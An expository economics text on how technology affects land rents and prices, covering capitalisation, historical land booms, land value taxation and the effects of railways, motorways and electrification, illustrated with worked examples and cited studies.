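In *The Declining Economic Importance of Agricultural Land* (1951), the economist Theodore Schultz explained why farmland was becoming less important to the economy. A richer society devotes a smaller share of its resources to producing food, because well-fed people spend most of any extra income on other things. Within farming, land had not become a larger part of the costs, even though machines had replaced a great deal of labour. Better seeds, fertiliser and feed let farmers produce more on each acre, which had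 much the same effect as adding acres.

The formula can include this second reason if L is multiplied by A, the amount that each acre produces:

land spending / other spending = k × (C / (A × L))^(1/ε − 1)

Suppose ε is 0.5 and land starts at 10% of spending, as before. If C doubles while yields stay the same, land's share rises to 18%. If yields also quadruple, land's share instead falls to about 5%. So an ε below 1 lowers land's share when technology raises yields by a larger factor than C. Ricardo had already concluded that landowners lose when farming improves but demand for grain stays the same.

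George expected improvements in production to enrich landowners because he assumed that people always want more of things that need land. This turned out to be wrong for food, but it is closer to right for homes. Finlay and Williams found that when American households spend 10% more overall, they spend about 7% more on housing, while their food spending rises considerably less.

Farmland also competes with distant land, while urban land mostly doesn't. A London baker can use Canadian wheat, but a London office worker needs a home within reach of the office. A new railway across the prairies can therefore lower rents in Norfolk. Technologies that make the firms and workers around a city plot more productive raise its value instead of creating a substitute for it.

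Taller buildings and faster travel are the urban equivalents of fertiliser. But travel has improved more slowly since the mid-twentieth century, and planning rules often forbid taller buildings, whereas few governments have stopped farmers from growing more wheat on a field.

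## From rents to prices: expectations, interest rates and taxes

Land prices swing more than rents, as they did in the American slump after 2006, because buyers have to guess how much rent a plot will earn far into the future. Converting those expected rents into a price today is called capitalisation. Land prices therefore often jump before a new technology has changed rents, and sometimes collapse even though the technology works.

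### From rent to price

Suppose a plot earns a rent of R this year, the rent grows by g every year, and buyers want a yearly return of r on their money. Later rent is worth less today, because money invested now would grow in the meantime. Adding up all the future payments gives:

P = R / (1 + r) + R(1 + g) / (1 + r)² + … = R / (r − g)

The formula works only if r is larger than g. The owner earns R / P in rent and g from the rising price, and the two add up to r.

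| Rent | Required return (r) | Expected rent growth (g) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5% | 2% | $333,000 |
| $10,000 | 5% | 3% | $500,000 |
| $10,000 | 4% | 2% | $500,000 |
| $10,000 | 4% | 3% | $1,000,000 |

If buyers start to expect rents to grow by 3% a year instead of 2%, the price rises by 50% at a required return of 5% and doubles at 4%, even if the current rent stays the same.

Three-quarters of the price in the first row pays for rent more than ten years away, so a short boom should raise the price much less than a lasting one. If buyers expect rents to grow by 3% a year for ten years and by 2% a year after that, the price rises by only 9%. For the price to jump by a large amount, buyers must believe that the technology will keep raising rents for decades.

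Buyers also pay more before the rent rises. Suppose they learn that a canal will open in five years and double the rent on the first plot. The plot's price rises by 87% at once, to about $622,000, and by opening day it is twice what it would have been without the canal. Someone who compared prices just before and just after the opening would find no effect.

The formula overstates the effect of interest rates. American house prices have typically been only about 7% higher when real interest rates were one percentage point lower. Buyers probably expect low rates to rise again, and higher prices also encourage building.

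### Chicago in the 1830s

In 1830 Chicago was a hamlet of a dozen log huts. The Erie Canal had opened a water route from New York to the Great Lakes five years earlier, and land prices had risen in the towns along it. Illinois planned another canal that would connect Chicago to the Mississippi.

Homer Hoyt, who worked in Chicago real estate, spent eight years studying the city's land records for his 1933 book, *One Hundred Years of Land Values in Chicago*. Hennessy's (1934) review of the book quotes his totals for the 211 square miles that the city later covered.

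| | Value of all the land |
|---|---|
| 1830 | $168,800 |
| 1836 | $10.5 million |
| 1842 | $1.4 million |
| 1856 | $126 million |
| 1873 | $575 million |
| 1877 | under $250 million |

Land values fell by 87% between 1836 and 1842. Hoyt had to fill many gaps in the early records, so the figures are approximate.

According to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Panic of 1837*, Britain raised interest rates in 1836 and American banks followed. Work on the canal had barely begun, so it wasn't to blame for the crash. Illinois, which had borrowed heavily to build canals and railways, defaulted and had largely dismantled the programme by 1841. Boats finally used the canal in 1848, railways arrived soon afterwards, and by 1856 the land was worth twelve times its 1836 peak. The canal and railways did more for Chicago than most buyers in 1836 could have expected, but many of those buyers had borrowed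 and could not keep their land for twenty years.

Most of the plots earned no rent in 1836, so buyers had to guess their future value. Suppose they gave Chicago an even chance of matching New York's land prices in 15 years, expected New York's prices to grow by 5% a year, and wanted a 10% return. They would have paid about a quarter of the New York price. In the centre of Chicago they paid less than a sixth on average, although a few plots by the river cost far more. If buyers later wanted a 20% return and cut the odds to one in four, the price would drop by 86%, almost exactly the fall in Hoyt's totals.

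*A Nation of Gamblers* (Glaeser, 2013) studied nine American land booms and found that reasonable beliefs could usually justify both the high prices and the low ones. This is evidence against the idea that buyers were simply irrational. But it also makes the formula a poor test for a bubble, because small changes in r, g or the odds can justify almost any price.

### Manhattan in the 1920s

Steel frames and lifts let builders put many more floors on a plot. Glaeser shows that office rents in 1929 were high enough to justify what Manhattan's builders paid for land. The economists Tom Nicholas and Anna Scherbina used sales records to build a price index for Manhattan property, which includes buildings as well as land. Prices peaked in the third quarter of 1929, fell 67% by the end of 1932 and stayed near that low for most of the Depression. A typical property bought in 1920 had lost 44% of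 its value two decades later, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, a stock market investor did about five times as well as a property owner, counting dividends and rents.

Skyscrapers also worked as expected, but they supplied so much space that they pushed rents down, an effect Glaeser thinks the builders underestimated. A builder who expected rents of $10,000 to grow by 2% a year would have paid $333,000 for the first plot in the table. If the new towers and the slump cut the plot's rent to $7,000 and ended the growth, it would be worth $140,000, or 58% less. The Depression reduced demand at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the actual fall was due to new building.

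Glaeser thinks the most common mistake buyers make in American land booms is to look at current rents and forget that high prices will lead other people to build.

### Can land cost more than its rents are worth?

In both booms, buyers were paying for expected rents, though they may have misjudged them. Hirano and Toda (2023) argue in *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* that land can cost more than the present value of its rents even when everyone forecasts correctly.

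In one model, people work when they are young and put a fixed fraction of their wages into land, which they sell to the next generation when they are old. The price of land therefore grows as fast as wages. Rents grow more slowly than wages if labour productivity grows faster than land productivity and the elasticity of substitution between labour and land is above 1, so that producers can easily replace land with labour. The price of land then keeps rising relative to its rent. Buyers still earn a normal return, because the next generation will have higher wages and pay more.

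The overvaluation can take many decades to become a large share of the price. Suppose wages grow by 2% a year, rents grow by 1%, and land initially costs 30 times its yearly rent. In a simple version of the model without uncertainty, about 4% of the initial price is overvaluation. After 70 years, land costs 60 times its rent and 19% of the price is overvaluation. After 140 years, land costs 120 times its rent and the overvalued share is 43%.

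The condition on substitution is the hardest to defend. Hirano and Toda cite studies that estimate the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs at 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial property in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and about 1.25 in Chicago and Berlin. These figures measure only how easily builders can use less land, and Finlay and Williams's results suggest that households are much less willing to give up space. If the overall elasticity is below 1, rents grow faster than wages and the argument fails.

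Hirano and Toda reply that returns on land would then rise without limit, which has never happened. That result depends on their assumption that savers always put the same fraction of their wages into land. In practice, we would expect people to pay more for an asset whose income grew so fast.

In the version of the model with cities, overvaluation also requires construction to keep getting more productive relative to land. A technology that makes only office workers more productive doesn't cause it. American construction productivity fell slightly between 1950 and 2018, so it is doubtful that this condition has held in the United States. Savers can also buy shares or gold, and the model cannot determine how much of any overvaluation would then be in land. The model shows that overvaluation is possible, but it is weak evidence that land in today's productive cities is overvalued.

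### Credit and land speculation

Lenders can push up land prices too, because buyers can use the land as security. *Credit Expansion, Land Speculation, and Low-Interest-Rate Policy* (Hirano and Stiglitz, 2025) examines how this affects the rest of the economy. Suppose an entrepreneur has $100,000 and wants to buy a $100,000 plot and some machines. If the bank lends half the price of the plot, the down payment is $50,000, which leaves $50,000 for machines. If the bank lends 60% instead, the down payment falls to $40,000, which leaves $60,000. But other buyers can also borrow more, and if they bid the price up to $150,000, the down payment rises to $60,000 and only $40,000 is left for machines.

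In the model, investment in machines drives growth, so easier lending against land causes a temporary boom followed by slower growth. Low interest rates can have the same effect. Existing landowners gain, while later generations earn lower wages. Hirano and Stiglitz cite research on 117 countries since 1940, which found that productivity growth tended to slow after lending to property and construction grew quickly, and to speed up after lending to manufacturers grew quickly.

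That pattern fits the model, though it doesn't prove that land lending caused the slowdowns. The model also depends on strong assumptions, notably that each firm's investment makes all the others more productive. But if the model is right, a land boom around a new technology can absorb money that would otherwise have helped firms adopt the technology.

### A tax on land value

George's remedy for the landowners' gains was to tax land rent. The formula shows who would pay. If the owner has to pay a yearly tax of t on the value of the land, then:

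P = R / (r + t − g)

A 1% tax lowers the price of the first plot from $333,000 to $250,000. A new owner pays $2,500 a year in tax and keeps $7,500, which is 3% of the price, the same return an owner earned before the tax. The person who owned the plot when the government announced the tax bears the whole loss of $83,000, which is the present value of all future tax payments.

The tax also makes prices less sensitive to optimism. When expected growth rises from 2% to 3%, the price of the taxed plot rises by 33%, compared with 50% without the tax. A tax on the price can never collect the whole rent, because the price falls as the tax rate rises. A 10% tax would collect about 77% of the rent.

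### Two studies of one Danish reform

Danish towns have taxed land since 1926. In the 2000s, yearly rates ranged from 1.6% to 3.4% of the land's assessed value. In 2007 the government merged most of the country's 270 municipalities into larger ones, each with a single rate. The rate rose in 139 areas, by 0.34 percentage points on average, and fell in 105. Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, used 211,209 sales of single-family homes from 2001 to 2008 to test whether prices responded.

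Prices in the two groups of areas moved together until the government announced the reform in 2004, then diverged. By 2007, an extra yearly tax of 0.1% of a home's value had lowered its price by about 4.3%. The formula predicts this drop if buyers discount future tax payments at 2.3% a year, and Høj and colleagues conclude that prices reflected the tax in full. The estimate is also compatible with rates of roughly 1.5% to 5%. The effect was much smaller in 2008, which they attribute to the financial crisis and new official valuations.

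Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared neighbouring municipalities, followed repeat sales through 2019, and predicted the tax changes from data a decade older than the reform. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out full capitalisation unless buyers discount the future at more than 8% a year. They also found no effect when they compared homes in the same area whose land made up different shares of their value. These homes should have faced different tax increases but received the same public services.

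One suggested explanation is that Danish rent rules, which let landlords add a tax increase to the rent, shifted part of the burden onto tenants. This is less convincing for owner-occupiers, who have no tenant to charge. When two similar houses stand near a municipal border, buyers should pay less for the one with the higher tax, unless they don't notice the tax or get something in return. Comparing houses near a border is still the better way to exclude other causes, since house prices boomed unevenly across Denmark in those years. It therefore remains unsettled whether the present owner bears the whole tax in practice, although the theory is sound.

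### Objections and replies

If the theory is right, the tax can be unfair to recent buyers. Someone who paid $333,000 last month loses a quarter of that, while the seller keeps the gains of the past thirty years. For this reason, Høj and colleagues recommend changing the tax gradually. But delaying the tax gives owners limited protection, because buyers anticipate it. If the government announces today that a 1% tax will start in ten years, the price falls at once to about $271,000, so the owner still bears about three-quarters of the loss that an immediate tax would cause. Smaller rate changes protect owners better than long notice does.

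Critics fear that the tax will force pensioners with valuable land but little income out of their homes. A common reply is that they could postpone payment until the home is sold. In Denmark, Nielsson and colleagues found that higher land taxes didn't make owners more likely to sell, although fewer older homeowners lived in the areas where taxes had risen.

Valuing land separately from buildings is a more practical difficulty. It is feasible, since Danish officials do it with statistical models based on sales, supplemented by the judgement of individual valuers. But they also raised the average assessed value of the land under single-family homes by 50% between 2007 and 2008, just as the financial crisis hit. If valuers mistake some of a building's value for land value, part of the tax becomes a tax on building.

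Governments can also weaken the tax by granting exceptions. Skak (2014), in *Forvridningseffekter af jordbeskatning*, argues that Denmark's lower rates for farmland keep too much land in farming and make cities too dense. A uniform tax would avoid this problem.

Nielsson and colleagues found that the land value tax had no effect on the development of empty plots in Denmark, though some supporters expect it to push owners to build. The stronger argument for the tax is that it neither encourages nor discourages building, so a city can use the revenue to cut taxes that do discourage it.

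### Where the law stands

American cities usually tax land and buildings at the same rate. Suppose a car park and a block of flats stand on plots worth $100,000 each, and the block itself is worth $900,000. At a rate of 1%, the car park's owner pays $1,000 a year and the block's owner $10,000. If the city halves the rate on buildings and raises the rate on land to 3.25%, it collects the same $11,000, but the car park's owner now pays $3,250 and the block's owner $7,750.

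Two states passed laws in April 2026 that allow such split rates. Virginia's governor signed a bill on 6 April that covers Charlottesville and Falls Church, as Infocville's *Governor Spanberger signs bill allowing Charlottesville to tax land and improvements* (2026) reported. The bill also covers Fredericksburg and Newport News, bringing the number of Virginia cities with this power to eight. PolicyRisk explains that in the four new cities, the rate on buildings must be above zero and no higher than the rate on land, and the city must hold a public hearing first. Kentucky legislators overrode the governor's veto to let Louisville tax land and buildings separately within its old city limits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Kentucky Authorizes Property Tax Land, Improvements Sub-Classification* (2026). Louisville may not use the change to raise more money overall.

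Neither law imposes a tax. Most of the Virginia cities that have had the power for two decades, including Fairfax and Roanoke, have never used it, according to *The 2026 State Land Value Tax Enablement Wave*, an entry on a wiki that favours George's ideas. Their caution is understandable, since property makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of the 29 rich countries with OECD figures.

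The German state of Baden-Württemberg introduced a land value tax in January 2025, and it survived a court challenge. Doucet (2026), who campaigns for such taxes, concedes in *Does Georgism Work?* that its effective rate is quite low. No government has adopted George's full proposal to replace all other taxes with a tax on the whole of land rent.

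## Railways, streetcars and cars

Cheaper transport makes the places it connects more productive, because farmers and firms there can reach more customers, suppliers and workers, and this raises land rents. It also brings more land within reach of each city or market, and the added competition pushes down rents on the best-placed land. Railways, streetcars and cars had both effects, so landowners gained a great deal in some places and lost in others.

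### What happens when travel gets cheaper

The one-centre city described earlier has a million workers, a radius of 15 km and commuting costs of $1,000 a year for each kilometre. Suppose a faster train halves that cost. If nobody moves in, every land rent halves. If people elsewhere can move in and were no better off than the city's residents, they keep arriving until the savings are gone. By then the city has a radius of 30 km and four million workers.

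| | Before | Cheaper travel, same population | Cheaper travel, free migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent, plot in the centre | $15,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Yearly rent, plot 5 km out | $10,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| Yearly rent, plot 15 km out | $0 | $0 | $7,500 |
| Yearly rent, plot 25 km out | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| All land rent in the city | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Rent and commuting per worker | $15,000 | $7,500 | $15,000 |

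With a fixed population, commuters receive the whole saving in commuting costs plus a transfer from landowners. Workers gain nothing if people can migrate freely, and total land rent quadruples. The owner of the central plot is no better off in that case, and most of the increase goes to owners further out. The calculation leaves out agglomeration economies. If the elasticity of productivity with respect to city size is 0.05, workers in a city four times as large would also be about 7% more productive, which would attract still more people.

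Assuming free migration is more accurate if only one city gets the train. If every city gets it, people have little reason to move, so the result is closer to that with a fixed population.

### American railways and farmland

In the nineteenth century, moving a ton of freight by wagon cost about 23 cents a mile, compared with less than a cent by rail or boat. A farmer 40 miles from the nearest river or railway therefore spent about $9 to deliver a ton of wheat that sold for less than $30. Farmland that far out was worth little for growing grain, however fertile it was.

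Comparing counties that got a railway with counties that didn't would give a misleading estimate of what the railways were worth. A new line in Iowa also affects farmers in Ohio, who now have to compete with Iowa's grain, and the comparison would count Ohio's loss as part of Iowa's gain. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, avoided this problem by measuring each county's market access:

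market access of county o = sum over all other counties d of (population of d) / (cost of trading with d)^θ

The trading cost is a multiple, so 1.1 means transport adds 10% to the price of goods. The exponent θ measures how quickly trade falls as that cost rises, and Donaldson and Hornbeck use a value of about 8. A distant market of a million people then counts as 467,000 if transport adds 10% to the price, and as only 123,000 if it adds 30%. The measure also captures how a railway can raise a county's market access even if it runs through a different county.

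Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped US railways and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland values rose about 0.5% more where market access rose 1% more. From this they estimated that US farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890 without any railways. More canals and better country roads could have made up for only a little of the loss.

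Donaldson and Hornbeck assumed that landowners captured the whole gain, so their estimate is not evidence that they did. In their model, workers move freely and would live equally well with or without railways, so any loss from removing the railways falls on land. This assumption is easier to defend for the United States in 1890 than for most countries, because millions of people were arriving from Europe and could have stayed at home.

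### Why estimates of the railways' value differ

The economic historian Robert Fogel had reached a much smaller figure in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. He calculated what moving the same farm goods by boat and wagon would have cost in 1890. The extra cost, which he called the social saving of the railways, came to about 2.7% of national output. The saving was small mainly because the United States had many navigable rivers, lakes and canals. In Mexico, which had few, economic historians have found much larger savings.

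The 60% and 2.7% figures differ mostly because the first is a share of farmland value and the second is a share of national output. The yearly rent on all American farmland was only about 5% of national output in 1890, so a 60% fall in its value amounts to a yearly loss of about 3.2% of output. Two very different methods therefore give nearly the same estimate of what railways were worth to farming.

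The estimate for manufacturing is much larger. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, applied the market access method to county records from the Census of Manufactures. According to Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?*, they found that without railways American productivity would have been 25% lower in 1880 and 28% lower in 1890, compared with about 3% in 1880 by Fogel's method.

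Fogel's method assumes that the economy already uses its labour and capital well, so that a worker or a dollar would produce about as much in one place as in another. On that assumption, the railways' only benefit is the freight cost they save. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that many counties used too little labour, capital and materials. Suppose a workshop spends $100 a year on wages and materials and sells the result for $130, but can't borrow to expand. If a railway brings it enough customers to double in size, it makes $60 a year over its costs instead of $30. The workshop is no more efficient, because it still gets $1.30 for each dollar it spends, but the economy gains another $30 a year. *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Becker Friedman Institute, 2020) describes this as the difference between ratio productivity, which stays the same in this example,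 and aggregate productivity, which rises.

The larger figure depends on how much of the $30 is a real gain. If part of it pays the owner for taking risks, or if census takers missed some of the firm's capital, expansion was worth less to the economy than Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate. Even so, the argument that a freight bill understates the value of a railway is convincing, because nineteenth-century firms clearly struggled to raise money.

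If both estimates are roughly right, farmland's gain of 3.2% of output was about a ninth of the total. Urban landowners must have received some of the rest, but manufacturing uses little land, and the extra revenue went first to the owners of firms.

Railways also cost some landowners money. Producers in counties on navigable rivers had faced little competition for local customers until railways let distant producers sell to them. English farm rents also fell for about two decades from the late 1870s, as railways and steamships brought American grain to Europe.

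### London's steam railways

In a city, railways mainly changed where people could live. A horse-drawn omnibus in nineteenth-century London averaged about 6 miles an hour, and a train about 21. In half an hour, a train passenger could travel more than three times as far and reach up to twelve times as much land, though only where there were stations.

*The Making of the Modern Metropolis* (Heblich, Redding and Sturm, 2020) measures how railways affected London property values using the valuations that English parishes made for local taxes, a practice dating back to 1601. These rateable values are estimates of the annual rent a tenant would pay for each property, after repairs and insurance. The paper uses them for each borough from 1831 to 1921. They cover nearly all homes, shops, offices and factories in London, including those that were never sold, but they combine the value of the land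 with that of the building.

The City of London, the historic core, had about 130,000 residents in 1831 and fewer than 14,000 in 1921. Over the same period, its daytime population more than doubled. The City's share of all London property value reflects both of transport's effects on land. It fell from 14% to 9% in the first half of the nineteenth century, as the built-up area spread. It recovered to 11% in the decades after 1851, when residents were leaving fastest and offices were replacing homes, then fell again as the suburbs kept growing.

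Railway companies chose routes where they expected passengers, so the areas near stations might have grown quickly anyway. Heblich and colleagues checked this by comparing each parish with its own earlier trend. Parishes showed no unusual growth in the decades before their station opened. Afterwards, population rose well above trend in the outer parishes and much less in central ones.

To estimate the effect on the whole city, they built a model of where Londoners lived and worked, fitted it to the 1921 census, and removed the railways. The results depend on what else changes in the model. The last two columns of the table compare the lost property value, added up over all future years, with the £66 million it cost to build the network.

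| What responds to the railways | Population without railways | Property value without railways | Lost value as a multiple of building cost, at 5% interest | At 3% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only where people live and work | −13.7% | −12.5% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Also building, and productivity near other firms | −26.1% | −31.6% | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Also how pleasant busy neighbourhoods are | −51.5% | −53.3% | 10.6 | 17.7 |

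The last row is the least certain because it relies on an estimate that neighbourhoods become much more attractive as they fill up. Heblich and colleagues get that estimate by assuming that nothing else made the suburbs systematically better or worse places to live, relative to the centre, over ninety years. Better drains and a growing taste for gardens could both have changed the suburbs' relative appeal.

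Property values and population fall by similar percentages in every row, so property value per resident would have been between 7% lower and 1% higher without the railways. In the model, then, London's landlords gained mainly because the railways let one to four million more people live in London, who would otherwise have paid rent to landlords elsewhere. Heblich and colleagues don't subtract those landlords' losses.

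Some of the property value also paid for construction. In the two versions with new building, the supply elasticity of floor space is 1.83, which implies that about 35% of any extra property rent goes to land (1 / (1 + 1.83)). On that basis, the gain to landowners alone was between 2.2 and 6.3 times the cost of the railways across all three rows.

Passengers gain nothing in these calculations, again by assumption, because living standards in the rest of the country are fixed and people move to London until they are no better off there. Heblich and colleagues note that railways also reached the rest of Britain, which would have made people there better off and drawn fewer of them to London. The London figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on what landowners received than to a measurement of it.

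Railway investors had a much smaller share of the gain than the owners of fields near new stations, who had spent nothing on the lines. London's railway companies paid dividends of around 3% to 5% on their ordinary shares, about what an investor could expect elsewhere. The Metropolitan Railway was a rare exception among British companies because it kept land along its route and built housing estates there.

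### Streetcars

Streetcars, or trams, were slower than trains but stopped far more often. In London they hardly changed how far people could travel. Horse trams, introduced in 1860, were no faster than omnibuses, and electric trams reached only about 8 miles an hour after 1901 because the streets were crowded. Many passengers used them to get to and from railway stations.

Streetcars mattered more in American cities, where tracks ran for miles along straight main streets. The evidence on land values there is suggestive but imprecise. For *Land Values in Chicago, 1913–2010*, Ahlfeldt and McMillen (2014) digitised a valuers' guide that gave a price per square foot for almost every block in the city. In 1913 land was expensive downtown, along the lake and along the main avenues, with dozens of small local price peaks where two major streets crossed. Ahlfeldt and McMillen describe these crossings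 as shopping districts that served local people before most of them had cars. Streetcar passengers also changed lines there, so the owner of a corner plot had customers from four directions.

Most American streetcar companies charged a flat five cents, often because the city required it. The fare was low and did not rise with distance, so more of the streetcar's benefit went to landowners. Henry George had predicted that land values would rise as a railway monopoly's charges fell. Some promoters therefore bought land before building the line. In Los Angeles, Henry Huntington's Pacific Electric made little or no money carrying passengers, while his land companies sold plots along its tracks.

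Streetcars also influenced land use long after they had gone. Los Angeles closed its last line in 1963, but Leah Brooks and Byron Lutz found that neighbourhoods near the old stops are still denser than others, partly because planners later allowed denser building there. Similarly, Ahlfeldt and McMillen found that Chicago's land prices in 1913 predict how densely built its housing was in 2003 better than its land prices in 1990 do.

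### Cars and motorways

Trains and streetcars raised land values mainly near their stops, and most lines led to the centre. Cars could reach any plot with a road, so they opened up the land between the railway lines and allowed people to live, shop and work without going downtown.

Chicago's land price gradient, the rate at which land gets cheaper with distance from the centre, flattened between 1913 and the 1960s. In 1913, land 10 miles from the centre cost far less than land 2 or 5 miles out. By the 1960s, average prices at the three distances were almost the same, and very high prices survived only in a small area downtown. The city's most expensive land lost more than half its real value between 1913 and 1990, as its price rose from $148 to $800 per square foot while consumer prices rose about 13-fold.

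Chicago also lost factories and residents in those decades, and many white families left for reasons that included race and schools, so cars were not the only cause. The best evidence on the effect of transport alone comes from studies of motorways.

In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?*, Baum-Snow (2007) used a 1947 plan for the American interstate network to estimate how motorways affected city populations. The planners wanted to connect cities for trade and defence, so the number of motorways planned for a city should not depend on local demand for commuting. The federal government later paid 90% of the cost, and nearly all the planned roads were built. Baum-Snow estimated that one new motorway through a central city reduced its population by about 18%. Between 1950 and 1990, the combined population of America's central cities fell by 17%, and he calculated that it would have grown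 by about 8% without the interstates.

Cox, Gordon and Redfearn (2008), in *Highway Penetration of Central Cities*, considered an effect of 18% implausibly large and argued that motorways were not a major cause of suburban growth. Baum-Snow's totals partly support that argument. Metropolitan areas as a whole grew by 72%, so even without motorways their central cities would have lagged 64 percentage points behind instead of 89. Motorways therefore explain a little over a quarter of the gap. Rising incomes, cars on ordinary roads, crime and segregation have to explain the rest. The estimate for a single motorway could still be right, because a motorway can move many people even if other causes move more.

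Baum-Snow's later study, *Urban Transport Expansions and Changes in the Spatial Structure of US Cities* (2019), examined the hundred largest metropolitan areas from 1960 to 2000. It estimated that each road running outwards from the centre moved 14% to 16% of the central city's resident workers to the suburbs, but only 4% to 6% of its jobs. Shops and wholesalers were the most likely to leave, and finance and property firms the least. This fits the evidence that firms are more productive when they are close to each other, and it helps to explain why downtown land remained the most expensive in Chicago even when the land around it had become cheap.

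In a model based on these estimates, each new road had the following effects on the central city:

- Land rents fell by 4.3% to 8.6%.
- Residents' income after commuting costs rose by up to 2.4%.
- Housing costs fell by up to 1.3%.

About half of the income gain came from the extra land that the motorways opened up for homes and firms, and most of the rest came from shorter journeys. The average metropolitan area gained 2.7 such motorways between 1950 and 2000. If their effects compound, they lowered central land rents by 11% to 22%.

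These losses were small compared with what residents gained. If housing takes a third of a household's budget and land is 23% of the cost of housing, as in Albouy's figures, land rent is about 8% of household spending. One road then costs central landowners 0.3% to 0.7% of residents' spending, while residents gain up to 2.8% from higher incomes and cheaper housing combined. At the top of both ranges, landowners lost about a quarter of what residents gained. The upper figures may be too high, and they leave out the noise and pollution the roads caused and the homes they destroyed.

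The model keeps each metropolitan area's population fixed, as in the case above where every land rent halves. That is reasonable because the network reached nearly every large American city within a few decades. Farmers and developers who owned land near new junctions gained, sometimes enormously, so the losers were mainly people who owned homes, shops and small blocks of flats in the older districts between downtown and the suburbs.

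Central land, once cheap, later became more expensive. Since the 1960s, Chicago's land prices have risen much faster 2 miles from the centre than 5 or 10 miles out, even though the motorways are still there. By 2005, land was expensive across much of the North Side. In the slump after 2006, average prices fell fastest within 2 miles of the centre and did not fall at all 10 miles out.

Ahlfeldt and McMillen don't test why the centre recovered, but bid-rent theory suggests a possible explanation. Roads filled up, so travel stopped getting faster, while the earnings of downtown professionals rose, so they lost more potential income for each hour in traffic. Self-driving cars could reverse the recovery if passengers can work or sleep on the way.

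### Land's share of the gain from each technology

The estimates that attribute all of the railways' benefit to landowners assume that workers would have been equally well off without railways. Under that assumption, the gain to American farmland was worth about 3% of national output a year, and London's landowners gained several times what the lines cost. So many people migrated to both places that landowners probably received a large part of the local gain. But the gain to farmland was small compared with the railways' total benefit in Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimates, so American landowners as a group most likely received less than half of that benefit.

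Motorways caused losses for landowners in central cities, while drivers, suburban households and the owners of newly accessible land gained. There is no comparable estimate for streetcars. Evidence from their corner plots and land companies shows that owners near the tracks did well, and passengers benefited from low fares and new neighbourhoods.

National house prices were nearly flat in the century before 1950, which also suggests that landowners as a whole didn't get most of the gain from faster travel.

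## Electricity, lifts, computers and remote work

Railways and cars changed the value of land by changing how easily people could reach it. Other technologies affect it by changing what people can do on a plot and whether they need to be there. Firms bid for land where an invention can only be used in certain places or works better there, but they have less reason to pay for a particular plot if the invention lets people do the same work anywhere. Electricity, lifts, computers and remote work each had some of both effects.

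### Electricity

A factory that ran on water or steam needed a river or a supply of coal. Electric power can travel along a wire, but until the 1920s it could not travel far, so American power companies built their plants near cities. Lines were also expensive, and a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. By 1930, 85% of non-farm homes had electricity, compared with fewer than 10% of farms. Nearly all farms had it by 1960.

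Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, studied 2,162 rural counties between 1930 and 1960, when utilities opened more than 600 large power plants. Farms near a plant were more likely to get electricity. The utilities chose sites for their fuel, cooling water and access to city customers, and farmers bought less than a tenth of a typical plant's output. So without the plant, a county that gained one nearby should have developed much like its neighbours.

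When the nearest power plant was 10 miles closer, farmland and farm buildings were worth 0.45% more, homes were worth 0.52% more, and rents for homes were 0.37% higher, but pay did not change measurably. The Rosen-Roback model can explain this pattern. Electric machines halved the time needed to milk a herd, which made farm work more productive and tended to raise pay. Washing machines saved about nine hours a week, and a pump saved a typical household a mile of walking each day to fetch water, so people would accept lower pay to live in a home with electricity. The two effects on pay roughly cancelled, but both made land more valuable.

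From these figures, Lewis and Severnini calculated that a typical farm would have given up 24% of its yearly income to get electricity, and that better homes accounted for 60% of the benefit. Like Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate for railways, the calculation assumes that land values reflect the whole benefit. It also extrapolates far beyond the data. A plant 10 miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point. Scaling this up to a county where every farm has electricity implies that farmland more than doubled in value. If nearby plants also helped farms in other ways, such as by making power cheaper for those already connected, the 24% is too high.

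*Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) examined the cheap government loans that paid for many rural power lines in the 1930s. The loans raised crop output and helped prevent falls in land values during the Depression, but they did much less for the rest of the local economy.

Once every county had electricity, the advantage of getting it early should have disappeared. Lewis and Severnini tested this by comparing counties where access improved mostly before 1940 with counties where it improved mostly between 1940 and 1960. The table shows how far ahead the early counties were.

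| | 1960 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of farmland and farm buildings | 2% | 12% |
| Value of a typical home | 4% | 10% |
| Rent of a typical home | 2% | 6% |
| Population | 3% | 13% |
| Pay per worker in shops | 3% | 2% |
| Pay per worker in factories | 4% | 6% |

The early counties' lead in land values was small in 1960 and grew for three decades, so most of it appeared after the other counties had caught up in electricity. Lewis and Severnini suggest that early electricity helped families and builders choose one place among many similar ones, and that later arrivals followed them. Near metropolitan areas, the early counties had about a fifth less farmland than the late ones by 2000, probably because suburbs had replaced farms. In remote counties, farming kept expanding. Land values in the early counties rose considerably more than pay did, but renters did not clearly lose, because a 6%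 rise in rent costs a household that spends a third of its budget on housing only about 2% of that budget.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to modernise one of the poorest parts of the United States. The TVA built hydroelectric dams, a 650-mile navigation canal and many roads, and sold electricity to local distributors at reduced rates. In the early 1950s, federal subsidies were worth about 10% of a typical household's income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

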